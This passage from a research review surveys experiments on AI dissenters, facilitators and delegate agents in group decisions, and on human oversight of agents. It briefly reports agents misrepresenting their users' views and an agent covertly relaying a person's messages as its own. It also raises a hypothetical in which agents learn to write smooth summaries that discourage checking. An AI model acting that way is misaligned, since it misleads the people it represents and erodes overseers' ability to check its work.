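Agents may also argue too gently for their disagreement to be useful. People who discussed ethical problems with agents in *Ethics Training Agents* (2026) complained that the agents accepted too much and rarely rebutted anyone. But participants found agents' objections less upsetting than other people's, which could make the objections easier to consider calmly.

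*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), a research agenda for AI systems that answer in several voices, describes a design in which users must commit to a position before the AI shows them counterarguments. That design uses a single AI voice, but a director with a panel could also write down her own answer first. Doing so would at least let her check later whether the panel had changed her mind and whether the change had helped.

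Sasahara and colleagues propose comparing three displays, each of which would explain how much disagreement to expect. The first shows each adviser's verdict. The second adds the margin and an estimate of how likely the majority is to be right. The third gives a single reconciled answer, with access to the full panel. The researchers haven't tested these displays, but the second most directly addresses the problem in the experiments, where people reacted to dissent without knowing how much it should count. They could judge that from a record of how often past three-to-two majorities were right.

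Even a good estimate of the majority's accuracy doesn't account for the harm a mistake would do. Sasahara and colleagues would keep a minority warning visible whenever it points to a serious risk. If four agents recommend the screening tool and the fifth reports that it misses a form of the disease that can quickly cause blindness, the director should check that claim even if such majorities are usually right.

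## Whether an AI dissenter improves a human group's decision

An AI agent that objects during a group's discussion may prompt members to share facts that only one of them knows. The most encouraging evidence comes from the hiring experiment by Córdova and colleagues, in which 26 of 46 groups chose the right candidate when an AI facilitator took part, compared with 15 of 46 without one. But dissent was only one of the facilitator's three tasks, and other experiments have had mixed results.

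### How the facilitator chose what to say

Groups of three strangers used a text chat to choose one of three candidates for a professorship. Each candidate had ten ratings, for things like publications and teaching, and members knew that the right choice was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. Candidate A had four, and B and C had three each. Everyone saw four of the ratings, and each member also saw two that the others didn't. As a result, a different candidate looked best to each member, so the groups began in disagreement and one member already had reason to favour A, the right choice.

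The system checked for new messages every ten seconds. When it found one, GPT-5 scored how useful a summary, a nudge and an objection would be. A summary scored higher when members were discussing several things at once or asking what they had covered. A nudge scored higher when someone had gone quiet or hadn't mentioned any specific ratings. An objection scored higher when all three members agreed quickly without exploring alternatives, and lower when they were already arguing.

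Suppose two members say that C looks strongest and the third agrees. The model might score a summary at 50, a nudge at 60 and an objection at 85. Because 85 is above the threshold of 70, GPT-5 writes an objection of fewer than 75 words. The objection names the group's favourite, picks a rival and argues for the rival. If someone posts while GPT-5 is writing, the system discards the objection and scores the conversation again.

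The facilitator saw only the ratings that members mentioned, but the shared facilitator had a list of the kinds of rating each member held, such as teaching and mentorship scores. A private facilitator had this list for its own member. An agent in a clinic meeting would rarely have such a list, so it would be harder for it to ask the right person the right question.

### How much of the gain came from dissent

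Chance alone would rarely produce a gain this large, but the experiment can't show how much of it came from the objections. Nearly everyone with a facilitator saw a summary, but only 56 per cent of people with a private facilitator and 76 per cent of those with a shared one saw an objection. Comparing people who saw an objection with people who didn't wouldn't isolate the effect of objections, because the system objected mainly when a group was agreeing quickly.

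Much of the effect may have come from the summaries. The system was instructed to count each candidate's exceptional ratings, and that count determined the right answer. A group could benefit from an accurate running count even if no one challenged its favourite.

Sharing more facts explains only part of the gain. Unaided groups mentioned an average of 1.7 of the six privately held ratings for candidate A. Groups with a shared facilitator mentioned 2.3, a reliable increase. Those with private facilitators mentioned 1.9, an increase that could be due to chance. Yet groups made 26 right choices with either kind of facilitator.

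Groups with either kind of facilitator also sent almost 60 per cent more messages agreeing on a choice, and their odds of voting unanimously were more than four times those of unaided groups. Only a unanimous vote for A counted as correct, so more agreement could by itself produce more right answers. If half of the unaided groups voted unanimously, the private facilitators would have raised that share to about 80 per cent, and most of the gain in right answers would come from agreement alone. If 70 per cent did, better choices would explain more than half of the gain.

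Córdova and colleagues also worked out whether each member had seen enough ratings by the end to conclude that A was best.

| Facilitator | Groups right when every member had seen enough | Groups right when at least one member hadn't |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 15 (60%) | 6 of 31 (19%) |
| Private | 10 of 12 (83%) | 16 of 34 (47%) |
| Shared | 13 of 19 (68%) | 13 of 27 (48%) |

Most of the additional right choices came from groups in which some members hadn't seen enough evidence. Usually only one member had, and the others may have taken that person's word. They may also have responded to remarks such as "A has many exceptional qualities", which don't count as sharing a rating because they don't mention a specific one. Persuading people to trust the colleague with the best evidence is useful, but Nemeth expects a different benefit from dissent, that people think more widely. The discussions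 also didn't get longer, whereas groups that disagreed in the pilot-selection experiment by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues talked for much longer.

### More facts without better decisions

*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) tested a facilitator that was not told to dissent. In the study, 281 groups of five were asked to choose a host city for a sporting event. In 70 of the groups, GPT-4o posted a message every 90 seconds, encouraging quiet members to speak and tracking each city's pros and cons. Like the hiring facilitator, it began with no information about the options.

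These groups mentioned about three more of the 30 available facts than unaided groups did. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61 per cent of these groups, compared with 39 per cent of unaided groups. But 23 per cent chose the best city, compared with 31 per cent of unaided groups, though this difference could be due to chance. Human facilitators, who were ordinary participants without special training, made no clear difference either.

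Lack of information was no longer the main obstacle. In 63 per cent of the groups with an AI facilitator, the facts that members mentioned favoured the best city by a simple count of good and bad points. At least two in five of these groups therefore chose another city even though the facts in their own chat favoured the best one. This fits Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt's finding that people judge new facts by their first preference.

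The facilitator's objections may not explain why the hiring groups did better, because the experiments also differed in other ways. The hiring groups were smaller, used a newer model and had an explicit rule for identifying the best candidate. They also began divided, whereas every member of the city groups started with the same wrong favourite. The clinic's partners, who all prefer tool A, are more like the city groups. An objection should be most valuable to such a group, but Córdova and colleagues leave testing this to future research.

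### Objecting to the AI or to the majority

When a group takes advice from an AI, a dissenter can challenge either the advice or the group's majority. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compared the two in an early experiment with 120 groups of two or three people. The groups predicted whether defendants would reoffend within two years. Members first answered alone, then saw a prediction from an AI called RiskComp, discussed the case and voted.

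GPT-3.5 played devil's advocate in four versions. It objected either to RiskComp's prediction or to the group's initial majority, and it either posted three short criticisms at the start or took part throughout. The interactive versions classified each new message as analysis, a question or neither. If a message was analysis, they replied with a challenge only if it supported the answer they opposed. A fifth set of groups had no devil's advocate.

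Only the interactive agent that objected to RiskComp made groups statistically significantly more accurate than groups without an agent. The gain was roughly six percentage points on a typical case. The evidence is weak, because a difference this large would arise by chance nearly 5 per cent of the time, and the researchers tested four versions of the agent. In a direct comparison, objecting to RiskComp was only marginally better than objecting to the majority. Chiang and colleagues suggest that the agent may have argued too poorly to change a majority's mind, or that challenging people's own views may have made them less willing to talk. The agent used GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models, so poor arguments may be less of a problem now.

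The two targets also overlap. On a yes-or-no question, if RiskComp and the majority agree, both kinds of agent argue for the same answer. If they disagree, an agent that opposes the majority defends RiskComp, and one that opposes RiskComp defends the majority. Which kind of agent is better should therefore depend partly on how often the AI adviser is right. RiskComp was right on only about 56 per cent of the cases from which the researchers drew, but on 75 per cent of the practice cases that participants saw. A group whose AI adviser was right nine times out of ten would have much less to gain from an agent that disputed every recommendation.

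However, a weak AI adviser can't be the whole explanation. RiskComp did worst on Black defendants with few earlier crimes, whom the researchers had deliberately left out of its training data. Accuracy improved mainly for the other defendants, and none of the agents reliably stopped groups from following wrong predictions.

Groups with the most successful agent rated their own performance lowest. They rated the usefulness of their teammates' information 3.8 out of 5, compared with 4.4 in groups without an agent. They also wrote much more. Constant argument may have made the discussions unpleasant even where it improved the decisions, so a group's satisfaction is a poor guide to whether a dissenter is helping.

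### Three seniors and a junior

Researchers have mostly measured satisfaction in groups with unequal power. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) formed 12 groups of four Korean participants, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". Each group chose an employee to promote and a contractor to hire. The instructions led the seniors to prefer safe options and the junior to prefer a bold one, and the seniors would decide whether the junior received a bonus. In one of the two tasks, GPT-4o challenged the majority's view about every eight messages, usually with a question.

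When the agent took part, average satisfaction with the process rose from 3.9 to 4.7 on a seven-point scale among juniors, and from 5.5 to 5.8 among seniors. Psychological safety, or how free people felt to disagree, didn't change reliably, and neither did mental workload. One junior said the agent made it feel as though "it wasn't just me who had a different opinion".

*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* describes a larger experiment with 24 groups. In half of them, the agent also relayed the junior's private messages as its own views, without the seniors' knowledge. Some averages and interview remarks match those in the earlier paper, so the other 12 groups appear to be the groups from that paper, which would mean the two papers aren't independent evidence.

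| Juniors' average | No agent | Agent makes its own objections | Agent also relays the junior's views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety (1–7) | 4.3 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| Feeling marginalised (1–7) | 3.5 | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| Satisfaction with the process (1–7) | 3.8 | 4.9 | 2.9 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

Relaying juniors' objections through the AI agent was meant to protect the juniors but left them feeling less safe. Seniors often dismissed the agent's messages, and one explained, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." No one took this personally when the agent had made up the objection, but a junior who had sent it saw her own view dismissed and couldn't say that it was hers.

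Neither version clearly made juniors speak more. They sent about the same number of messages in all three conditions. They typed about 23 per cent more text with the relay than without an agent, but the increase wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The relay also gave them more work, because they had to follow the discussion, write to the agent and wait for its next turn, by which time the group might have moved on. Only 12 juniors used each version, so the estimates of these differences are imprecise.

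The agent may have been easier to ignore because its position changed. It had to oppose whatever the majority currently favoured, and seniors noticed that it shifted as the group did. It therefore lacked the consistency that Nemeth and colleagues found important in human minorities.

Final decisions matched the seniors' preference about 80 per cent of the time. Since the options had no right answer, the experiment can't show whether the agent improved the decisions. *Amplifying Minority Voices*, the paper on the relay, warns that amplifying minority opinions without checking them may introduce new biases. According to *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026), most research on AI devil's advocates has used tasks whose answers can be verified. The promotion and contractor tasks are closer to ordinary management decisions but harder to score.

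### Who should see the message, and when

If a clinic's founder dominates a discussion, an agent could privately ask her to let the others speak, since a public request might embarrass her or start a quarrel. *Rethinking Group Recommender Systems in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) lists this choice between public and private intervention among the recurring problems in designing agents for groups.

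Of the studies here, only the one by Córdova and colleagues directly compares private and shared facilitators. Groups with private facilitators made the same number of right choices as groups with a shared one, but with 46 groups of each kind, the true difference could be as large as 20 percentage points in either direction. People rated the shared facilitator higher on seven of eight questions, especially on whether they felt they were collaborating with it. Some people with private facilitators disliked that their teammates were getting different messages.

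Earlier research suggests the opposite. *Can You Say This for Me?* (2026) cites a finding that private prompts are more effective than public ones and better liked. It also cites evidence that a socially prominent agent can suppress people's critical thinking. The best audience may depend on the message. A reminder to speak concerns one person, but an objection to the group's favourite option concerns everyone, and a partner who receives it privately must decide whether to pass it on. The hiring experiment can't test this, because each facilitator sent all three kinds of message to the same audience.

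*Can You Say This for Me?* also proposes a different relay for people meeting in the same room. Each participant can privately give a point to a shared virtual character, which says it aloud. If participants know that the character's words come from someone present, they may take them more seriously than the seniors took the agent's.

The experiments also used different rules for when the agent spoke.

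| Experiment | Who saw the agent's messages | When it spoke | Effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Córdova and colleagues | One member or the whole group | When a model judged that it would help | More groups chose correctly |
| Alsobay and colleagues | The whole group | Every 90 seconds and when addressed | No clear effect |
| Chiang and colleagues | The whole group | At the start, or in reply to members | A small gain in one of four versions |
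| Lee and colleagues | The whole group | After about every eight messages | Not measured |

The adaptive facilitator had the best results, but it also differed from the others in its model, task and messages, so its timing may not be the reason. None of the experiments compared adaptive and fixed timing with everything else the same. Chiang and colleagues came closest by comparing criticism at the start with criticism throughout, and they found no reliable overall difference in accuracy. Participants' comments suggest that timing matters. One senior told Lee and colleagues that the agent was useful at first as a trigger for thought, but became easier to ignore as the discussion went on. Participants in the reoffending experiment also gave up on an agent that kept repeating itself.

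### One dissenter or several agents

None of these experiments compared a single dissenter with several agents that argue among themselves in front of a human group. Song and colleagues varied the number of agents, but each group of agents faced only one person.

Adding more agents that know the same things would probably help little. In a hidden profile, only the partners know the missing facts, so three agents reading the group chat would know no more about these facts than one would. A second agent might add more if it had different information, as Qian suggests for debates without people.

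More agents would also take up more of the partners' attention. The AI facilitator tested by Alsobay and colleagues averaged 79 words per message, compared with nine for human facilitators. If three agents wrote at that length and also answered one another, the partners could spend much of a short meeting reading instead of sharing what they knew.

It is also unclear how an AI dissenter compares with a human one. None of these experiments included a person appointed as devil's advocate or compared the agent with a colleague who sincerely disagreed. The researchers who tested the relay suggest comparing an agent with a second human junior, who might support the first junior more than an agent would.

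Simulating the human groups with AI models would be a cheap way to make such comparisons, but the results could mislead. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026), models that replayed people's discussions agreed more than the people had. A dissenter's effect depends on how readily a group agrees without one, so a simulation that gets this wrong can't show how much an agent would help the partners.

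## How much of the decision people should hand to agents

In the hiring experiment by Córdova and colleagues, only people voted, but GPT-5 chose which rival candidate to argue for and counted the ratings that determined the right answer in its summaries. People can therefore keep the authority to decide while agents do most of the work leading up to the decision.

Definitions of delegation differ on what people hand over along with the work. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines delegation as the transfer of authority to carry out a task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) also includes responsibility and accountability in its definition. A clinic director who delegates only in the narrower sense still has to answer for the result.

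### The parts of a decision

Before anyone argues about the clinic's screening tool, someone has to frame the question, list the options and supply evidence. Then someone argues, weighs the arguments and chooses, and someone answers for the result. The table shows who usually does each part under four arrangements. A person who steers the agents can interrupt them, correct them and give them new material. A person whom an agent represents takes no part while the agent deals with other people's agents.

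| Part of the decision | Person judges a debate | Person receives a joint answer | Person steers the agents | Agent represents the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing the question | Person | Person | Person, who can change it midway | Whoever starts the discussion |
| Listing options | Person, who assigns the sides | Mostly agents | Both | Agents |
| Supplying evidence | Agents | Agents | Both | Agent, from what the person has told it |
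| Arguing | Agents | Agents | Mostly agents | Agents |
| Weighing | Person | Agents | Both | Agents |
| Choosing | Person | Person, who can reject the answer | Person | Agents, through a voting rule |
| Answering for the result | Person | Person | Person | Often unclear |

The early parts of a decision, such as choosing which options to consider, can matter as much as the final choice. If the director asks which of two tools to buy, neither agent arguing for a tool has a reason to mention that the local hospital could screen her patients instead. If the agents give her a joint answer, she can still reject it, but she would have to weigh the evidence again herself to have a good reason.

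### Agents that deliberate on people's behalf

The main argument for delegating more to agents is that people have too little time to join most of the decisions that affect them. Suppose a health authority asks 300 clinics how to spend its eye-care budget. The director of one clinic can't read the other 299 replies, let alone respond to them, but an agent that knew her views could.

The Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues published in 2024 and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, hands part of a group's deliberation to a model. People write their opinions, the model drafts a statement for the group, and the model revises it after they criticise it. In a large British study, people rated its statements above those of human mediators, but they still had to write, read and come back for the next round.

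*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where agents take part in discussions while their users are absent. An agent first interviews its user and keeps notes in a text file called its memory. At intervals the user sets, the agent looks through the open discussions, joins those where it judges that it knows enough, and writes an opinion based on its memory file. The user may not know that the discussion exists. A user can also send the agent to a particular discussion, and the agent then interviews them on that topic before joining.

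The agents don't argue back and forth. Each can read all the opinions, propose a statement for the whole group and rank everyone's statements. A voting rule called the Schulze method then compares the statements in pairs. Suppose nine agents rank three statements about the screening tool:

- Four prefer buying now, then a trial, then not buying.
- Three prefer not buying, then a trial, then buying now.
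- Two prefer a trial, then not buying, then buying now.

The trial beats buying now by five to four and beats not buying by six to three, so it wins, although it was the first choice of only two agents. (The method has a further rule for cases where no statement beats all the others.)

Discussions on Habermolt have no rounds and no automatic end. Users can edit their agent's memory, opinions, rankings and statements at any time, and the site then recalculates the result. Every week the site emails each user about one of their agent's actions, which another model has picked as the most likely to misrepresent that user.

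When Low and colleagues wrote their report in May 2026, the site had 140 discussions, 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. The researchers tested whether agents expressed their users' views by measuring how similar the opinions in each discussion were, on a scale where 1 means practically identical. Opinions that agents wrote from memory averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those written after an interview on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory opened with the same phrase. Agents with longer memories didn't write more distinctive opinions.

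These results suggest that an agent may fall back on its model's usual view when it knows little about its user's view. But only 33 of the opinions came from topic interviews, and people willing to do one may already have had more distinctive views. Similarity is also an indirect measure, since users who agree should have similar opinions.

Low and colleagues also compared the site's winning statements with those from nine other methods, using ten discussions and two AI models as judges. One judge rated the site's statement as more representative of the agents than a statement from a single model call in 62 per cent of comparisons, and the other did so in 93 per cent. Both rated the site's statements as vague, giving them 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how readily a policymaker could act on them. Statements from a single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. The researchers conclude that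 a statement can't be both fully representative and specific, but their judges disagreed about how representative the specific statements were. One chose the specific statement as more representative in 26 per cent of comparisons, and the other in 87 per cent. The researchers didn't ask the users whether the statements represented them.

Only 8 of the 91 people whose site-hosted agents had submitted opinions ever revised one. The rest may have been satisfied with the opinions, or may never have read them. Correcting an agent's memory changes only its later opinions, so users whose agents had submitted the most opinions would have the most to fix by hand.

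### Whether representation is fair

Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, asked people to compare being represented with taking part themselves. The 746 participants divided a budget among four AI safety priorities in three ways: they spoke for themselves in a discussion with four AI agents, had an agent interview them and speak for them, or had a single AI interview them and write the policy alone.

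Most people preferred to speak for themselves, but they preferred having an agent to the single AI. On average, having an agent closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and taking part, and 82 per cent of the gap in perceived fairness. People also changed their own views more when they took part, and changing views is one of the main purposes of deliberation. The other members of the discussion were always AI agents playing invented people, so the experiment can't show how being represented by an agent compares with a meeting of colleagues. It also measured people's reactions to the process, which don't show whether the resulting budget was good.

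Representatives may not give everyone equal influence. Anthis and colleagues ran 5,947 further discussions in which agents represented simulated people, and measured how close the final budget came to each one's wishes:

$$S = 100 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{4}\left|p_k - g_k\right|$$

Here $p_k$ is the percentage the person wanted for priority $k$, and $g_k$ is the percentage the group gave it. If a person wanted 50, 30, 20 and 0 per cent and the group settled on 40, 30, 20 and 10, the differences add up to 20 and the score is 90.

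Simulated people got outcomes closer to their wishes when they told their agents to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers. Exaggerating the numbers helped less than stating them honestly. Agents that spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5 had more influence, and those that ran on Mistral Large had the least. Telling an agent to argue more logically made no measurable difference. A clinic that knew how to instruct its agent, or could afford a better one, might therefore gain influence over the others without having a better case. An agent representing someone may also give way to its peers, as the agent that Ko and colleagues tested did when most of its peers were wrong.

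### Advisers, coaches and delegates

How much people benefit from an agent may depend on how much they let it do. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 243 people in 81 groups of three. Each player had coloured chips with private values and could offer trades, such as seven red chips for three green ones, which the other two accepted or declined in private. Each group played three games, with a different kind of help from an agent in each, and players could ignore the help on any turn. All three kinds used Gemini 2.5 Flash.

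| | Adviser | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens on a turn | The agent suggests a move, which the person can change | The person plans a move and the agent comments | The agent moves, and the person can't veto it |
| Share of people who preferred it | 44% | 15% | 19% |
| Change in the group's gains compared with no AI, in points | +0.6 | +2.6 | +8.4 |
| Average joint gain from a trade offered with AI help | 3.20 | 2.90 | 3.29 |
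| Average joint gain from a trade offered without it | 2.68 | 2.75 | 3.11 |

The remaining 21 per cent of people wanted no AI. The group's gains are given as a percentage of the most it could have earned. The baseline is 53.7 per cent, the average for groups without AI in an earlier study.

People most often preferred the adviser, while groups gained most with the delegate. Zhu and colleagues blame a "human filter". People changed 29 per cent of the offers they asked the adviser to write, and they made the trade smaller more often than larger. When the coach commented on an offer, they changed it only 31 per cent of the time.

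The evidence for the delegate is weaker than this contrast suggests. A gain as large as 8.4 points would arise by chance about 3 per cent of the time, or 10 per cent after correction for testing three kinds of help. The filter doesn't explain the gain well, because the trades people offered with the adviser's help were about as numerous as the delegate's and worth almost as much. The larger difference was in the trades people offered without help, which were better in the delegate games. Perhaps the delegate's offers raised everyone's standards, but Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that better bargainers may have chosen to bargain without help in those games.

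The rules also made it hard to supervise the agent. Players had 60 seconds to make an offer, and the model used about 10 of them, which left less time to review the adviser's suggestion. Zhu and colleagues propose a veto window, in which the delegate's move goes ahead unless the person stops it, but they haven't tested this.

The researchers had already decided what counted as a good result in the game, so an agent could pursue a player's interests without asking what they were. But the clinic's partners may not know how much they value earlier diagnosis over shorter waiting times until they discuss it.

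### What people want to delegate

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. Each person judged nine of 45 scenarios, one from each of nine areas of life, which gave 2,601 ratings. The main question was how much of each scenario's task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it.

People chose to hand over the entire task in 15 per cent of ratings and none of it in 16 per cent. On a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (all), travel averaged 2.40 and communication 2.37. Work averaged 1.96 and physical health 1.95, both close to "a moderate amount". Mental health was lowest at 1.51. On a five-point scale, people trusted an AI agent less (3.02) than a human worker (3.41) or a team of both (3.43).

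People who trusted the agent more wanted it to do more, even after the researchers adjusted for their background and the kind of task. Those who feared that automation would make life less fulfilling wanted it to do less. Concern about privacy was not separately linked to how much people wanted the agent to do. These are associations, so they don't show that raising trust would make people delegate more.

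When people described how the AI should work, they asked for help or collaboration in 66 per cent of the answers and for the AI to carry out the task in 48 per cent. About a quarter of the answers included both requests. Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want "bounded autonomy", in which an agent does much of the work and a person stays involved or makes the final decision. One person wanted an agent to find appointment times but ask before confirming any.

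However, only 8.8 per cent of the answers explicitly asked for the right to review, approve or override what the AI did. Some people may have taken that right for granted. The question went only to people who wanted at least a little automation, which left out the most cautious. The respondents were also more at ease with AI than many people are, since 62 per cent viewed it positively, and they judged imaginary agents. The survey indicates what people find acceptable, but not which tasks they would be wise to delegate.

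### When approval becomes a habit

Tomašev and colleagues warn that people may keep "nominal authority" over decisions they no longer examine. They borrow the term "zone of indifference" from research on organisations, where it means the range of instructions a person follows without thinking about them. After a year of sound recommendations, the director might approve the next one without examining it.

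Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing agents can wear people down. Users have to approve one step after another, and many stop paying attention. Over time, they may also lose the skills they need to spot a mistake. Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation in 1983, because operators get less practice as machines take over routine work but still have to step in when something difficult goes wrong.

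The problem could also reinforce itself. If a company trains its agents on people's approvals, and tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, the agents will learn to write smooth summaries that discourage checking. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility in a position paper that draws on earlier research, some of which studied other kinds of automation or relied on self-reports.

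One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people documents to judge, while an agent asks them to authorise a series of actions they can barely follow. This reply works well for agents that act, but less well for advocate debate, which, like a search engine, gives the judge material to assess. A joint answer from peer debate falls somewhere in between.

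When agents are usually right, it is hard to tell from a person's record whether she is still checking their recommendations. Suppose the agents are right on 95 of 100 recommendations. A director who approves all of them unread will be right 95 times, and so will one who reads every page but misses the five mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues suggest testing reviewers by planting known errors among the recommendations. If the director approves eight of ten planted errors, she needs a break, more training or fewer recommendations to review. The researchers also suggest that people regularly do the underlying task without AI, and that nobody who benefits from an approval should give it.

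People who face constant requests to check things learn to dismiss them, so more checking isn't always better. Tomašev and colleagues would let agents proceed on minor matters and demand more from people when a decision is serious or uncertain. They would also consider how easily someone can check or undo the result, and how much the decision depends on personal preference. By these standards, the director could let an agent arrange a free one-month trial of the screening tool, but should read a five-year contract herself. Agents could collect the figures on missed cases, since she can check them against the trial report. The partners should weigh for themselves whether to spend the clinic's money on eye care or foot care, because that depends on their priorities.

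### Blame without power

In 2019, Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a complex system fails, even if they had little control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives the example of a nurse who has to catch a medical chatbot's dangerous recommendations and is blamed for missing one. Elish described a similar pattern in aviation, where certification covers the autopilot but not how the autopilot and the pilot work together. If the autopilot worked as certified, investigators can fault only the pilot.

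*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) found that people hold a human more responsible for a team's mistake when the other member is an AI. In four experiments, about 1,800 people read about a two-member team at a bank that had made a lending mistake, such as discriminating against applicants. The team had either two people or a person and an AI, and the story didn't indicate who was at fault. On a 100-point scale, participants gave the human 7 to 14 points more responsibility when the partner was an AI, even when they had to imagine being that person. They probably did so because they thought the AI had less freedom to act differently.

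This is only partial evidence for a moral crumple zone, because the bank employee wasn't powerless and all the stories were about lending. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) describes earlier findings that conflict. In one study of cars with a human and an automated driver, people blamed the automated driver less when both made a mistake, but in another study people blamed automated drivers more. People may also judge blame and compensation separately. In a third study, they held both developers and users responsible for harm by machines but expected developers to pay more.

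When one agent passes work to another, the director may not be able to find out where a mistake began. Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", set points where an agent would have to either accept liability for everything that happens later in the chain or stop and ask the person for new authority. A company would presumably have to back the agent's promise. The clinic's contract, for example, could require the vendor to pay if its agents misreport the trial. That would protect the director better than requiring her to sign every page.

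### Steering a debate about a diagnosis

To take responsibility for a decision that agents have debated, people need to be able to follow the debate and correct it. *Within the MDT Room* (Kuai, Xu et al., 2026) studies what this requires in the diagnosis of rare diseases. Hospitals often discuss such cases in a multidisciplinary team (MDT) of specialists. Several AI systems imitate these meetings by giving each agent a specialty, then give the doctor a diagnosis and a long log of the debate.

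Eight clinicians, including one vet, tried a system of this kind. None could easily tell which evidence supported which conclusion, because the agents mixed findings, guesses and citations in long blocks of text. Seven had trouble seeing where the agents disagreed. One pointed out that a dissenter in a real meeting interrupts, but here the conflicting views were in neighbouring paragraphs that looked the same. Six wanted to correct particular agents. One of the six noticed that an agent had misread a test, but by then the agent had already based further suggestions on the mistake.

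Kuai and colleagues then built MDTRoom, which divides the debate into three linked views:

- The patient's data stay on screen, with badges that show which agents used each test result and for which diagnosis. If two agents draw different conclusions from the same result, it gets a "Conflict" badge.
- Cards show each agent's diagnosis in each round and whether it has changed.
- A list of conflicts separates those that are still active from those that the agents have resolved.

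To intervene, a clinician selects a piece of data, writes an instruction and chooses which agents will receive it. Those agents then reconsider in a new round, and the earlier rounds remain available for comparison.

Twelve people with clinical backgrounds tested MDTRoom on one case and a version with a single long transcript on another, then rated both on seven-point scales.

| Rating (1–7) | MDTRoom | Transcript |
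|---|---|---|
| Could follow how agents' opinions changed | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| Could see why agents disagreed and what remained unresolved | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| Could correct one agent without restarting | 5.8 | 3.7 |
| Mental demand (lower is better) | 3.8 | 5.4 |
| Understood the reasoning overall | 5.3 | 4.8 |
| Confidence in the diagnosis | 5.7 | 5.4 |

Only the first four of the six differences are statistically reliable. All 12 people preferred MDTRoom. One said it had flagged exactly what made the case hard, the bone marrow biopsy and an antibody test.

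Each participant reached a working diagnosis, but Kuai and colleagues don't report whether the diagnoses were right, so the study can't show that seeing conflicts leads to better decisions. The participants were also already familiar with the two cases, whereas a doctor who needs help with a rare disease may never have seen it before. Eight of the 12 participants were 25 or younger.

Steering may also create false reassurance. One participant gave the agents her interpretation of a disputed finding, and their later reasoning made her more confident. But an agent that agrees after being instructed adds little independent evidence. A "Resolved" badge can mislead in a similar way, because an agent may have switched to the others' position without being given a good argument for it. Several participants began with a diagnosis in mind and read selectively, looking for agents that agreed or disagreed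 with it. This saves time, but people who read this way may still favor their initial diagnosis when they judge what they find.

### Whether a choice between framed arguments is free

Suppose the director reads a debate, asks questions and decides to buy the tool. The agents selected every fact and argument she read, but she arguably still decided freely. A juror hears only what the lawyers present, and a patient usually picks from treatments a doctor has listed, yet we normally think both make up their own minds. The director understood the reasons and could have rejected them. Each side also had an opponent to point out what it left out, so she may have been freer than with a single persuasive adviser.

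The opposite view is that a person can't freely reject an option she never learns about. If both agents run on the same model, they may overlook the same option, and neither will point it out. They can also steer her with accurate statements, since "finds 76 of 100 patients" and "misses 24 of 100" may leave different impressions. Her feeling that she chose freely doesn't prove that she did. In Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, people with panels of advisers reported little pressure but often followed wrong majorities. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study of real conversations with Claude in which people whose beliefs or actions drifted away from reality rated those conversations favourably.

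Both views are partly right, because a choice can be more or less free. Hearing others' arguments doesn't make a choice unfree, but it becomes less free as the person loses the ability to question the framing or add an option. That ability depends more on how the debate is set up than on who casts the vote. A director who can stop the debate and ask about the hospital's screening service has more control than one who can only name a winner.

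Before she reads anything from the agents, she could record her own answer, as Mitchell and colleagues also recommend, along with the question and the options she knows of. She could then check which of her options the agents dropped.
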